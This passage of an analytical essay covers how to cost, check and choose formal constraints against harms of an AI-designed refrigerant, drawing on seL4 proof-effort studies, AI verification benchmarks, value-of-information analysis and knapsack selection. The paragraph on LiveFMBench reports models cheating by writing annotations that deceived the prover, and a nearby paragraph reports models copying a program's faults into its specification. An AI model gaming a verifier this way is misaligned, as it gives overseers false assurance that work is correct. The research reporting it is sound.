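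Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found a strong linear relationship between person-weeks of effort and lines of proof, both across nine projects connected with seL4 and for individual engineers. Klein and colleagues give R² = 0.914 for the comparison across projects, so proof length accounted for about 91% of the variation in effort. For 24 individual contributions, R² was 0.93 between the hours engineers reported and the lines they changed. However, the two comparisons gave quite different rates of effort per line, so a team can't take a rate from seL4 and apply it elsewhere.

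Nobody knows the length of a proof before it exists, so a forecast has to use something that can be measured earlier. A plain-language description is a poor basis for one. Klein and colleagues used a standard industrial method to count the functions described in seL4's user manual, and the counts barely correlated with the amount of code behind each function (R = 0.19). The size of the detailed formal specification correlated closely with the amount of code (R = 0.95). This suggests that an estimate of the effort needed to prove a constraint on a refrigerant deserves little confidence until someone has drafted the constraint formally.

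### How proof length grows with the statement

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas (the intermediate theorems that make up a large proof) from seL4 and two other large software proofs. The proofs of these lemmas totaled about 215,000 lines. A proof's length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved, measured as the number of distinct definitions in the statement, including those that its terms rely on.

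The relation held within each of six projects, four of them parts of seL4, but the multiplier varied widely between projects. Engineers often state a lemma in more detail than it needs, for clarity or to help automated tools, which inflates its measured size. The researchers therefore used an "idealised" size that left out any definition that appeared in the statement but never in the proof. In most of the projects, the fit was much weaker without this adjustment.

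That makes forecasting harder, because we can't be sure which definitions a proof uses until it is finished. Klein and colleagues reply that an engineer who knows the subject could rule out the obviously irrelevant ones in advance. This may well work, but they didn't test it in their data.

A later study by Blanchette and colleagues looked at the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. Even with the adjustment, the quadratic relation fitted well (R² above 0.7) in only about 50 of some 200 articles. Software verification was best represented among the articles with the closest fit. Some mathematical theorems are obvious exceptions, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state but took centuries to prove. A constraint on a molecule could resemble a software property or a theorem like Fermat's, so the quadratic relation is only a reasonable first guess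 for a new constraint.

If proof length is b × n² for a statement of size n, a statement 10% larger needs a proof 21% longer, since 1.1² = 1.21. Suppose the warming constraint uses 20 definitions and the team adds two to cover a second way that the gas leaves the air. The expected proving time rises from 1.5 weeks to about 1.8. Proving is a quarter of the work on the constraint, so the total work grows by only 5% if the two definitions are easy to model.

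By the same arithmetic, proving unrelated constraints separately takes less effort than merging them into one statement. Two constraints of size n take 2bn² separately and b(2n)² = 4bn² merged, so separate proofs halve the effort. With k constraints of equal size, separate proofs divide the effort by k. The saving is smaller when the sizes differ. For example, constraints of sizes 1 and 3 take 10b separately and 16b merged.

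This saving is a theoretical maximum. If the merged statement just says "A and B", any competent prover will split it and prove each half separately, with no extra work. The extra work arises when a single condition mixes the two, such as a combined environmental score that adds warming to persistence. Splitting also fails when the parts depend on each other. microkerneldude doubts that anyone could have verified seL4 with less effort in pieces, since almost everything in the kernel connects to everything else and much of the effort went into properties of the whole.

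### Why later constraints can cost less

The seL4 team first proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code can do only what a shorter, more abstract specification of the kernel allows. They later added security properties such as integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission. The team proved integrity for the abstract specification, which has no pointers or memory layouts to reason about. Since the code can do only what that specification allows, the code has integrity too.

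Klein and colleagues report that proving the security properties on the specification was much easier and faster than proving them directly on the code. Transferring a property from the specification to the code isn't always automatic, and confidentiality needed extra care. But the laborious step of connecting the code to the specification was already complete, and the proof of each new property could reuse it.

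The time each constraint adds therefore depends on the order in which the team handles them. Suppose constraints A and B both need the same F weeks of shared work, plus a and b weeks of their own, respectively. Whichever comes first takes F weeks longer than it would have taken second, but the pair takes F + a + b weeks in either order. A team that judges A alone, and counts all of F against it, may reject A even though A and B together would be worth the effort.

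The refrigerant constraints overlap in this way. The reactions a gas undergoes in the air largely determine how long it stays there, and they also determine what it breaks down into. If one week of modelling serves both constraints, warming and the persistent breakdown product take nine weeks together, rather than the table's six plus four. That modelling would probably save little time on chronic toxicity, which involves different chemistry in the body.

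### What AI had changed by late 2026

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper, and therefore worth applying to far more software. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay at least its processing fees. People took four person-weeks to write it by hand in July 2025. The company would now "not be surprised" if AI agents did more than 95% of the work. That figure is an expectation rather than a measurement, although the company has experience with the task.

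In the October 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem, a typical proof is about as long as all the seL4 proofs put together. The proofs cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries and total about 180 million lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a news report on the project. One of the bugs Claude found during the project, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps to explain why years of random testing missed it.

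At the rate of the first seL4 proof, about 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. The linear relation between length and effort, which came from human engineers, therefore no longer predicts how much human work a proof takes. The 18,000 person-years don't measure labor saved, because nobody would have written these proofs by hand in that form.

Two choices reduced the rest of the work. The theorems came from existing fuzz tests, so they needed almost no new specification. All 239 proofs used the same mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they shared the effort of modelling. As a result, the guarantee covers only single-threaded programs with their libraries built in. A refrigerant team has no ready-made tests for chronic toxicity to translate into theorems, and no agreed model that its proofs could share.

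### Whether written constraints mean what people intended

CLEVER, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether an AI can turn an English description into a proved program. For each of 161 small programming problems, the AI must write a formal specification in the proof language Lean, prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed all four steps for only one problem.

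*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with agents built on three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result was 59 of the 161 problems solved. Much of the shortfall came from errors in the benchmark. The agents flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications as wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Where the premises were sound, the agents completed the full task in up to 96.2% of cases, and they proved programs correct against sound references in up to 92.3%. So for small, clearly described functions, the s in the cost formula is now around 0.9 for the best agents.

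The 80 errors matter more for choosing constraints than the success rates. People wrote these specifications for functions of a few lines, and half contained a mistake that remained until the audit. The specifications tended to be too permissive, for example by allowing a program to do anything when its input was invalid. If a harm constraint is too permissive, it allows the harm and the checker still accepts the proof.

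Among the 80 problems whose reference and supporting definitions were sound, Claude's specification proved equivalent to the reference in 65. In 13 others, the two specifications differed because the English allowed both readings, and in the last two Claude produced no acceptable specification. So even without errors on either side, two formal versions of the same sentence disagreed about one time in six. A team can check a constraint by having two people or models formalize it independently and then asking an AI to prove the versions equivalent. If the proof fails, the difference may show that "long-lived" meant ten years to one writer and a century to the other. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both writers can make the same mistake and, as Sosso and colleagues point out, two specifications that nothing could satisfy count as equivalent.

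The agents' own specifications were valid for up to 98.8% of the problems, by the agents' judgement and the researchers' inspection. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. On the collection of problems from which CLEVER is adapted, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced a good specification for only 28%. In the paper's test, a model tries to prove that the specification accepts each known correct output. The test also uses wrong outputs, made by introducing small faults into a correct program, and rejects the specification if a model can prove that it accepts any of them.

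The low score reflects the difficulty of proving more than the difficulty of specifying. Yang and colleagues ran the first half of the test on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, and for only 30% of these specifications could the best model prove that all the correct outputs were acceptable, so even a flawless specification would usually have failed. The models in this test date from late 2025 or earlier and each had three attempts at a proof, whereas Sosso and colleagues used newer agents that could search libraries and work through many cycles.

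The test is still worth copying. A refrigerant team could check its draft constraints against known compounds to see whether the ozone constraint rejects chlorofluorocarbons and the warming constraint accepts propane. This takes far less work than proving anything about all molecules, and it would show early on if a constraint is far too permissive.

A subtler problem is that a model may write the design's faults into the constraint if it can see the design. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models an English requirement and a program that might not satisfy it. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed against the generated ones. Some of these specifications were too weak to exclude the error, and others described the program's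 faulty behaviour as if it were required. More careful prompting did not fully fix this.

The practical solution is to finalize each constraint before the search for a design begins, and not to show candidate designs to whoever writes it. This should keep a design's faults from being copied into the constraint, but it doesn't help with constraints that are too weak.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found cheating in *LiveFMBench*, where they asked open-source models to annotate C programs so that an automated prover could verify them. Some apparent successes came from annotations that deceived the prover or ignored the program, and measured accuracy fell by about 20% once the researchers removed these cases. The most common errors apart from cheating were in loop invariants, which describe what stays true each time a loop repeats. These errors are less worrying here because a loop invariant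 mainly serves the proof. A wrong one usually makes the proof fail, which wastes time but doesn't let a harm through.

### The case for publishing verification burden

The verification burden is the effort of proving an artifact correct divided by the effort of producing it. If an AI uses 20,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) to produce a program and 300,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 15. For human work, managers have mostly had to guess at such figures, since people differ so much in skill and persistence. With AI agents, a researcher can measure the burden by running one agent to write the program and another to prove it correct, using the same model and tools each time, and counting the tokens each agent uses.

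A team planning to rely on proofs needs these numbers. If it underestimates the cost, it may promise proofs it can't afford, and if it overestimates the cost, it may leave out a constraint that would have been cheap. Success rates don't measure cost, because an agent that proves 90% of its theorems may have spent a hundred dollars on each or a hundred thousand. A useful report would give both costs, include failed attempts, and show how much the ratio between them varies across tasks.

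It would also need to state what the figures cover. Klein and colleagues estimated that verified software costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering for embedded systems. If writing the code costs the same either way, the burden is about four. A burden computed from seL4's 20 person-years drops by 45% if it leaves out the nine person-years of library work. Leaving that work out is reasonable for somebody planning a second project, but not for somebody starting from nothing.

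The strength of the specification matters even more. microkerneldude gives the example of a program that sorts a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order and have the right length, a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every output number to come from the input rules that out, but still allows a program that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification also requires each number to appear as often as it did in the input. The proof gets longer with each condition, even though the program being verified stays the same. A low burden may therefore mean only that very little was proved, so anyone who reports a burden should publish the specification with it.

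The refrigerant team wants to know how much effort the next constraint would add, given everything it has already proved and modelled. Even a well-documented burden measures something slightly different, the average over a whole project. It can also rise when AI reduces the effort of producing the design, even if the effort of proof stays the same. A more useful record for choosing constraints would list the effort each one took, in the order the team added them, with separate entries for modelling and checking.

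### Whether specification is now the scarce part

If AI can produce the proofs, people who can say what to prove may now be the scarce resource. Yang and colleagues write that specifications often take more effort than verification. In the refrigerant table, which uses invented numbers, proving and repairing take 9.3 of the 35 weeks. If AI removed 95% of that work, about 26 weeks would remain, and chronic toxicity would still need almost 16 of them. Any team that spends most of its time on modelling will likewise save less than half its total time by automating proofs.

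An experiment by Anthropic comes close to a direct test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in four software projects. Each bug broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. In one round the model had to infer the rule from the code, and in the other the researchers supplied it.

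| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Writing an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |

When given the rule, the model found nearly every bug, so the main obstacle was knowing what to check. This may be slightly overstated, because researchers who already know a bug can write the exact rule that exposes it, which a team listing suspected harms can't count on doing.

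Newer models also have less need to be given the rules. When they had to infer the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs by code review and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this gain came from memory, since the later models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing any code. But the count still rose from one to five on the nine bugs that no model recalled, so models are getting better at working out what a program is meant to do.

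Some proofs are still hard to produce. Lim and colleagues released challenge theorems about every legal sequence of calls to a library, and these are difficult for both AI and people. The CLEVER problems are far smaller than an operating-system kernel, and if proof length still grows with the square of the statement's size, a large constraint could use up a computing budget even when it needs little human time. For a team that pays for both computing and specialist time, a and r become mostly computing costs, while m and v remain mostly weeks of specialist work.

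Turning a clear English sentence into a formal one is now the easy part of specification. In checking, the CLEVER agents found 80 mistakes that people had missed. But where the text allowed two defensible readings, they could not tell which one the writer wanted. They also started from a complete description of each function. For chronic toxicity, an AI has no finished description to translate, and 12 of the 20 weeks go into working out how a molecule's structure leads to damage over years of exposure.

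## Deciding whether to investigate a suspected harm before specifying it

Before the refrigerant team spends twenty weeks specifying chronic toxicity, it could spend a few weeks finding out whether the AI's design is likely to be toxic. If the design is unlikely to be toxic, the team saves most of the twenty weeks. Otherwise, it has a much better reason to do the work. But a study also takes time, and for some harms the team would do better to write the constraint straight away or leave it out.

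Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966), an early paper in decision analysis, gives a way to decide whether to investigate. Howard considered a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company is unsure what the work will cost and what its rivals will bid. Howard asked how much it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid.

Howard's method starts with the expected profit from the best bid the company can make now. The company then works out the best bid and the resulting profit for each thing it might learn, and averages these profits using its current probabilities. The value of information is this average minus the expected profit from bidding now.

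Suppose the company thinks its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to $2 million. Its best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing the lowest rival bid would double that expected profit, so it is worth about $281,000. Although the company is very unsure about its own cost, knowing it would be worth only about $10,000, because it would hardly change the best bid, which would still be between $1 million and $1.5 million.

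### Perfect and imperfect information

For a team that wants to minimize loss, let d be a decision, such as writing a constraint or leaving it out, and let θ be the unknown fact. The expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = min over d of E[loss(d, θ)] − E[min over d of loss(d, θ)]

In the first term, the team picks one decision and lives with it whatever θ turns out to be. In the second, it learns θ and then picks the best decision for that case. If a study gives only an imperfect result y, its expected value is

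EVSI = min over d of E[loss(d, θ)] − E[min over d of E[loss(d, θ) | y]]

The inner expectation now uses the team's probabilities after it has seen y. EVSI stands for the expected value of sample information. Neither quantity can be negative, because the team can always ignore what it learns. Both leave out the cost of the study, which the team must subtract.

### What the refrigerant team would pay to know

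Each of the five harms may or may not be coupled to the objective. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the returned design has a harm if and only if that harm is coupled to the objective. The probability of coupling is then the p from the original table.

The team also needs to express work and harm in the same units. It can value a week of specialist work at the loss that week could avert if spent elsewhere. Here that is 5 points, so a constraint that takes c weeks to write uses work worth 5c points. Valuing work this way lets the team judge each harm separately, whereas under a fixed budget of weeks, time spent on one harm would leave less for the others.

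Leaving a constraint out causes an average loss of p × q × L, so it is better to write the constraint when p is above 5c / (q × L), labeled "threshold" in the table.

| Suspected harm | Cost of writing | Expected loss if left out | p | Threshold | Best choice now | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 5 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.05 | Write | 3.5 |
| Warming | 30 | 48 | 0.6 | 0.375 | Write | 12 |
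| Flammability | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Leave out | 0 |
| Chronic toxicity | 100 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Leave out | 60 |
| Persistent breakdown product | 20 | 32 | 0.4 | 0.25 | Write | 12 |

Without a study, the team would leave out chronic toxicity and accept an expected loss of 80 points. If it knew whether the harm was real, it would write the constraint only when needed. There is a 20% chance of that, and writing the constraint means a loss of 100 points, so the expected loss would be 20 points. Perfect information is therefore worth 80 − 20 = 60 points.

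The team would write the warming constraint now, for 30 points. With perfect information, it would need the constraint only 60% of the time, for an average of 18 points, saving 12. Perfect information would also save 12 points on the breakdown product, lowering the average from 20 to 8, and 3.5 points on ozone, lowering the average from 5 to 1.5.

Flammability is different because finding out whether the refrigerant is flammable would not change the decision. Even if the team knew it was, later checks would catch the problem nine times out of ten, leaving an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20. Writing the constraint also costs 20, so the team would gain nothing by writing it, and therefore nothing by studying flammability first.

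If the team would write a constraint anyway, a study can save at most the work of writing it, and only if the harm turns out to be absent. The value of perfect information is therefore (1 − p) × 5c, which is small whenever the constraint takes little work to write. For ozone it is 0.7 weeks of work, so the team should just write the constraint. If the team would otherwise leave a constraint out, the value is p × (q × L − 5c), or zero if that is negative. For chronic toxicity this is 0.2 × (400 − 100), or 60 weeks. The value is high because 0.2 is close to the threshold and a wrong decision in either direction would cause a large loss.

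### A test that is sometimes wrong

The team can investigate in at least three ways. It could search the literature for toxic effects of similar compounds, which is quick but covers only molecules that somebody has studied. It could simulate how candidate molecules behave in the body. Or it could do trial runs of the design search without the constraint, as it might to estimate p. A trial run is the most direct way to look for coupling, but somebody still has to judge whether the returned designs are toxic.

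Suppose the team combines a trial run with laboratory tests. The combined test detects the harm 80% of the time when it is present (its sensitivity) and gives a negative result 90% of the time when it is absent (its specificity). The harm would be present in 20 of 100 such situations, and the test would detect it in 16 of those. It would also give 8 false alarms among the other 80.

- **After a positive result (24 in 100),** the probability of harm is 16/24, or 67%. Leaving the constraint out would cost 267 points on average, so the team writes it for 100.
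- **After a negative result (76 in 100),** the probability is 4/76, or about 5%. Leaving the constraint out costs about 21 points on average, so the team leaves it out.

The average loss with the test is 0.24 × 100 + 0.76 × 21.05 = 40 points, down from 80 without it. The test therefore saves 40 points, or 8 weeks of work. If it takes three weeks, the net gain is 25 points.

A shorter study can also be worthwhile. A one-week literature search with 60% sensitivity and 70% specificity would be worth 12 points, or 7 after subtracting the 5 points for carrying it out. The three-week test offers a larger net gain, but the search may be the best choice if the laboratory is busy.

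A test as accurate as the toxicity test would be worth only 6 points for the breakdown product and 4.8 for warming, or about a week of work each. For ozone it would be worth nothing, although perfect information would be worth 3.5 points. A negative result would lower the probability of ozone depletion from 30% to about 9%, still above the 5% threshold, so the team would write the constraint whatever the result.

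Assuming that coupling determines whether the design is toxic also somewhat overstates the value of studies. Suppose instead that the returned design is toxic 80% of the time if toxicity is coupled to efficiency and 5% of the time if it isn't. With a 20% chance of coupling, the overall probability of toxicity is still 0.2. But learning for certain whether the two are coupled is now worth 44 points instead of 60, because some uncertainty remains about the particular design. Health economists call this quantity the expected value of partial perfect information. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) sets out good practice for this and other measures.

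### Choosing between toxicity tests

Regulators face a similar choice with chemicals already in use. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, fewer than a quarter of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce have the traditional toxicity or epidemiological data needed to assess their risk to people. The EPA therefore wanted to know whether a quick, rough test could be worth more than a slow, precise one.

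*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed, counting costs and benefits over 20 years. Before testing, the plausible values for the chemical's toxicity span a factor of ten million. The figures below are for a fatal effect and a regulator who weighs health benefits against the cost of reducing exposure.

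| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of test | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Time to result | 1 year | 5 years |
| Range of toxicity still plausible afterwards | Factor of 10,000 | Factor of 100 |
| Value if the result came at once | $9.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Cost of delay | $2.9 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Net benefit | $7.0 billion | −$2.3 billion |

Test B gives better information but leaves society worse off than no test. Howard's formulas never give information a negative value, but they leave out any loss from delaying the decision. Here, a regulator without a test would cut exposure by 73% as soon as possible, while one who orders Test B leaves people exposed for another five years. Even perfect information about toxicity would have a negative value if it took five years to arrive. This result assumes that the regulator does nothing during the test. Temporary controls would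 reduce the harm from the delay.

Hagiwara and colleagues also modelled a regulator who acts only when at least 95% sure that the risk exceeds a fixed limit. When the initial range of toxicity was narrower, a factor of 100,000, Test B had a net benefit of $1.4 billion and Test A $168 million. Test A was too imprecise to settle the question in 91% of cases, but it still had the higher return per dollar because it cost a thousandth as much. Return per dollar matters to an agency with thousands of chemicals to test on a fixed budget, while net benefit is the better measure for a team with a single refrigerant.

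The EPA then applied the framework to two real tests (Harrill, 2024, *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product*). The new test measures changes in gene activity in rats dosed for five days. With the assessment that follows, it takes less than a year and costs about $200,000. The traditional two-year rodent study takes eight years including its assessment, and costs about $4 million. Analysts compared the two tests in 360 scenarios with different exposures, population sizes, health costs and control costs. They based the initial range of toxicity on 1,522 estimates for known chemicals.

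For the regulator who weighs costs against benefits, the fast test was best in 82% of scenarios, and no testing was best in the rest. For the regulator with a fixed limit, the fast test was preferred based on net benefit in 89% of scenarios. The EPA adopted the fast test in March 2024.

The exceptions occurred when exposure was high or low. At high exposure, both tests had a negative net benefit for the first regulator, who should cut exposure immediately, much as the refrigerant team should write the ozone constraint without a study. At low exposure, the regulator with a fixed limit gained more from the traditional study in all three main scenarios. In one, the study's net benefit was $3.2 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for the fast test.

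Outside experts reviewed a draft of the case study in 2023. The EPA Board of Scientific Counselors' *Report of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Board of Scientific Counselors* (2024) found the approach sound but said it made a particularly strong assumption, that nobody knows anything about a chemical's toxicity beforehand. Nearly all chemicals have at least a measured lethal dose or an estimate based on their structure. The reviewers thought time and cost drove most of the results, and asked what would happen if the traditional process took six years instead of eight. The final analysis included durations of six, eight and fourteen years. The reviewers also warned against treating the result as support for dropping traditional tests in other contexts.

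### When the probabilities are guesses

The EPA could draw on data about known chemicals, but the refrigerant team made up its value of p, and it may have produced too few designs to correct that value. One objection is that a formula whose inputs are guesses produces only another guess.

A sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different inputs, shows how much the guess matters. The plausible range given earlier for chronic toxicity was 0.05 to 0.4. The table extends this range slightly in both directions and keeps the test's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 90%.

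| p for chronic toxicity | Best choice now | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Leave out | 6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Leave out | 15 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | Leave out | 30 | 15 |
| 0.2 | Leave out | 60 | 40 |
| 0.25 | Either | 75 | 52.5 |
| 0.4 | Write | 60 | 30 |
| 0.6 | Write | 40 | 0 |

A three-week test takes 15 points, so it is worth running if p is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The team only has to agree that p is probably in that range, which is much easier than agreeing on 0.2. Team members can support the test even if they disagree about whether to write the constraint.

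Overconfidence is harder to deal with. A team that puts p at 0.02 will skip the test as worthless and never find out if its estimate was wrong. One safeguard is to ask several people separately for a probability and run the calculation with the highest and lowest answers. Another is to do a quick trial run for any harm with a large L, even if it doesn't seem worth the time under the official estimate of p.

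The other inputs should be varied too. If the test's specificity were 70% instead of 90%, its value would fall from 40 points to 24, because the team would write more unnecessary constraints. If a week of work counted for 10 points, the test would be worth 16 points, or 1.6 weeks of work. In the comparison by Hagiwara and colleagues, doubling the maximum cost of controlling exposure turned Test B's net benefit from negative to positive. Test A had the higher return throughout that analysis, so the ranking of the tests by return was more reliable than the dollar figures.

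### One study, several harms

A study of how the refrigerant reacts outdoors could show both how long it stays in the air and what it breaks down into. Suppose the study takes four weeks, a loss of 20 points, and fully answers both questions. Perfect information is worth 12 points for warming and 12 for the breakdown product, so neither harm justifies the study alone. Together, the two answers are worth 24 points, which is more than the 20 lost, so the study is worth doing.

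Adding the two values is correct only if the decisions are separate, but these two constraints can share a week of modelling, so writing both takes 45 points instead of 50. Finding that one harm is absent then saves less, because the team may still need the shared modelling for the other. If the two harms are independent, the value of knowing whether each is present falls from 24 points to 20.2, barely more than the study takes.

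The joint value can also be higher than the sum. In the bidding example, knowing both the cost and the lowest rival bid is worth about $302,000, roughly $10,000 more than their separate values combined. A company that knows both can avoid winning a contract that would lose money. So the team should list the decisions it would make after each combination of findings and calculate the value of the whole study from that list.

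The same problem arises when one chemical damages health in several ways. Hagiwara and colleagues suggest adding the effects as a first approximation, but note that a fuller analysis would treat them as competing risks, because someone who dies of one effect can't later suffer another.

### When waiting has a cost

Delay matters less for a new refrigerant than for a chemical already in use, because nobody is exposed to a molecule that exists only as a computer design. But it does matter if the new refrigerant would replace a worse one. If the old refrigerant does 3 points of damage each week it stays in use, a toxicity test that holds up the whole project for three weeks allows 9 points of damage. Subtracting that and the 15 points of work leaves 16 of the test's 40 points.

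The team can often avoid the delay by having other people run the toxicity test while it writes the constraints for ozone, warming and the breakdown product. It has already decided to write those constraints, which take 11 weeks in the original estimates, so the test results may arrive before anyone needs them.

The value of speed also depends on the length of the planning period. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* compared toxicity tests by their cost per useful decision. Making a test five times cheaper consistently gave a fivefold benefit, because a programme could test more chemicals. When the planning period was short, making the test five times faster gave a benefit many times larger than that.

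### Very large losses with very small probabilities

Suppose a team member raises a sixth harm that would cause a loss of 1,000,000 points. Later checks would miss it half the time, and the constraint would take twenty weeks to write. Everyone agrees the harm is very unlikely, but nobody can say whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The team has a test with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

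| p | Expected loss if left out | Best choice now | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | Write | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | Leave out | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | Leave out | 0 |

If the probability is one in a thousand, the team should write the constraint even after a negative result, and if it is one in a hundred thousand, the team should leave the constraint out even after a positive result. The test is useful only between these probabilities, and even there more than 99.9% of its positive results would be false alarms. A range of probabilities helps much less here than it did for chronic toxicity, because the plausible range includes values that support writing the constraint, leaving it out, and testing first.

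Starting from the threshold is more useful. Writing the constraint loses 100 points and leaving it out loses an expected 500,000 × p, so the team should write it if p is above 1 in 5,000. The team can then ask whether its evidence is strong enough to put p below that figure. Often the main uncertainty is whether the team's reasoning is right. Suppose an argument puts p at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is mistaken and p is really 1 in 10. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the original figure. Checking the argument may therefore be more useful than testing the molecule again.

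The shape of the assumed distribution matters for the same reason. Hagiwara and colleagues used lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail, and the EPA Board of Scientific Counselors suggested trying others that might capture outliers better. If a distribution gives too little weight to extreme cases, a catastrophic harm will look safe to ignore, and the error won't be visible in the calculation.

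Some teams may prefer a fixed limit for such harms, like the second regulator's. That regulator takes no action while the evidence is unclear, which is dangerous when the possible loss is enormous. A design team could instead write the constraint unless it is at least 95% sure that the risk is below the limit. But people can imagine far more catastrophes than they can rule out, so the team would also need a minimum standard of evidence before it puts a harm on the list.

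## Selecting a set of constraints under a fixed budget

Once the refrigerant team has settled its estimates, it has to choose which constraints to formalize in the weeks available. Time spent on one constraint is unavailable for the others, so the team has to compare whole sets instead of judging each constraint separately.

Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Let vᵢ be the expected avoidable loss from harm i, which is p × q × L, and let xᵢ be 1 if the team formalizes constraint i and 0 if it doesn't. The team should

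maximize Σ vᵢxᵢ subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

The formula assumes that constraints don't interact, so formalizing one leaves the other harms as likely as before.

### Two simple rules and the best set

The team could fund constraints in order of expected loss, largest first, or in order of how much loss each removes per week of work. The loss removed per week is 30 points for ozone depletion, 8 each for warming and the breakdown product, 4 for chronic toxicity and 2.5 for flammability. Under either rule, the team skips any constraint that doesn't fit the remaining budget and considers the next.

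With 20 weeks, a team that starts with the largest loss spends all of them on chronic toxicity and removes 80 of the 200 points. If the team instead ranks constraints by loss removed per week, it first chooses ozone, warming and the breakdown product, which take 11 weeks. Toxicity doesn't fit into the remaining nine, so the team adds flammability, which brings the total to 15 weeks and 120 points removed. Adding flammability makes sense only because the spare weeks have no other use here. If a week were worth 5 points elsewhere, as assumed earlier, the team would do better to spend those four weeks there.

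With 25 weeks, the per-week rule still selects the same four constraints, which remove 120 points and leave ten weeks unused. But the constraints on ozone, toxicity and the breakdown product together take exactly 25 weeks and remove 142 points.

| Budget (weeks) | Largest loss first | Most loss per week first | Best possible | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 120 | 120 | 120 | All but toxicity |
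| 20 | 80 | 120 | 120 | All but toxicity |
| 25 | 142 | 120 | 142 | Ozone, toxicity, breakdown product |
| 26 | 128 | 120 | 142 | Ozone, toxicity, breakdown product |
| 30 | 160 | 120 | 160 | Warming, toxicity, breakdown product |
| 31 | 190 | 190 | 190 | All but flammability |

Formalizing the constraints against the largest losses first gives a worse result with 26 weeks than with 25. The extra week allows enough time to formalize the warming constraint after the toxicity constraint, but then no time remains for any others.

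### When the per-week rule fails

The per-week rule would always be right if the team could formalize any fraction of a constraint and remove the same fraction of the loss. With 25 weeks, the team would complete ozone, warming and the breakdown product, removing 110 points, then spend the remaining 14 weeks on toxicity, which takes 20, and remove another 56. No set of whole constraints can remove more than these 166 points. The rule can therefore fall short of the best set by no more than the loss attached to the first constraint that doesn't fit. This shortfall hardly matters if a team has fifty constraints that take about a week each, but it matters a lot when one constraint would use up most of the budget.

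In an extreme case, a team with 20 weeks might have two candidates, one that removes 5 points in a week and one that removes 80 points in 20 weeks. If the team follows the per-week rule, it picks the small one first and has 19 weeks left, which is too few for the large one, so it removes 5 points instead of 80.

A simple safeguard is to compare the rule's result with the best single constraint and take whichever removes more. This always achieves at least half of the best possible total if each constraint fits the budget on its own. The constraints the rule selects before reaching one that doesn't fit, plus that one, together remove at least as much as the best set, so one of those two parts must remove at least half as much as the best set.

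For a handful of constraints, the team can do better by checking every set. Five constraints give only 32 sets, but 30 give more than a billion. Dynamic programming avoids most of that work by solving smaller problems first. If V(i, b) is the most loss the team can remove using only the first i constraints and b weeks, then

V(i, b) = max[V(i − 1, b), vᵢ + V(i − 1, b − cᵢ)]

where the second option applies only if cᵢ ≤ b. Suppose toxicity comes last and the budget is 25 weeks. Without it, the other four constraints remove 120. With it, five weeks remain, in which the best choice is ozone and the breakdown product for 62, making 142. For 30 constraints and 100 weeks, this takes about 3,000 such comparisons. Another exact method, branch and bound, discards groups of sets that can't beat the best one found so far. Once the team has found the set worth 142, for example, it can ignore all 16 sets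 without toxicity, since none of them removes more than 120.

Even an exact solution depends on rough estimates. The 20 weeks for toxicity allow two attempts at the proof, and by the earlier figures both fail one time in four. If the team does ozone and the breakdown product first and then runs out of time on toxicity, it removes only 62 points. On average, the set worth 142 points removes 62 + 0.75 × 80 = 122, barely more than the other four constraints would, and those four leave ten weeks for delays.

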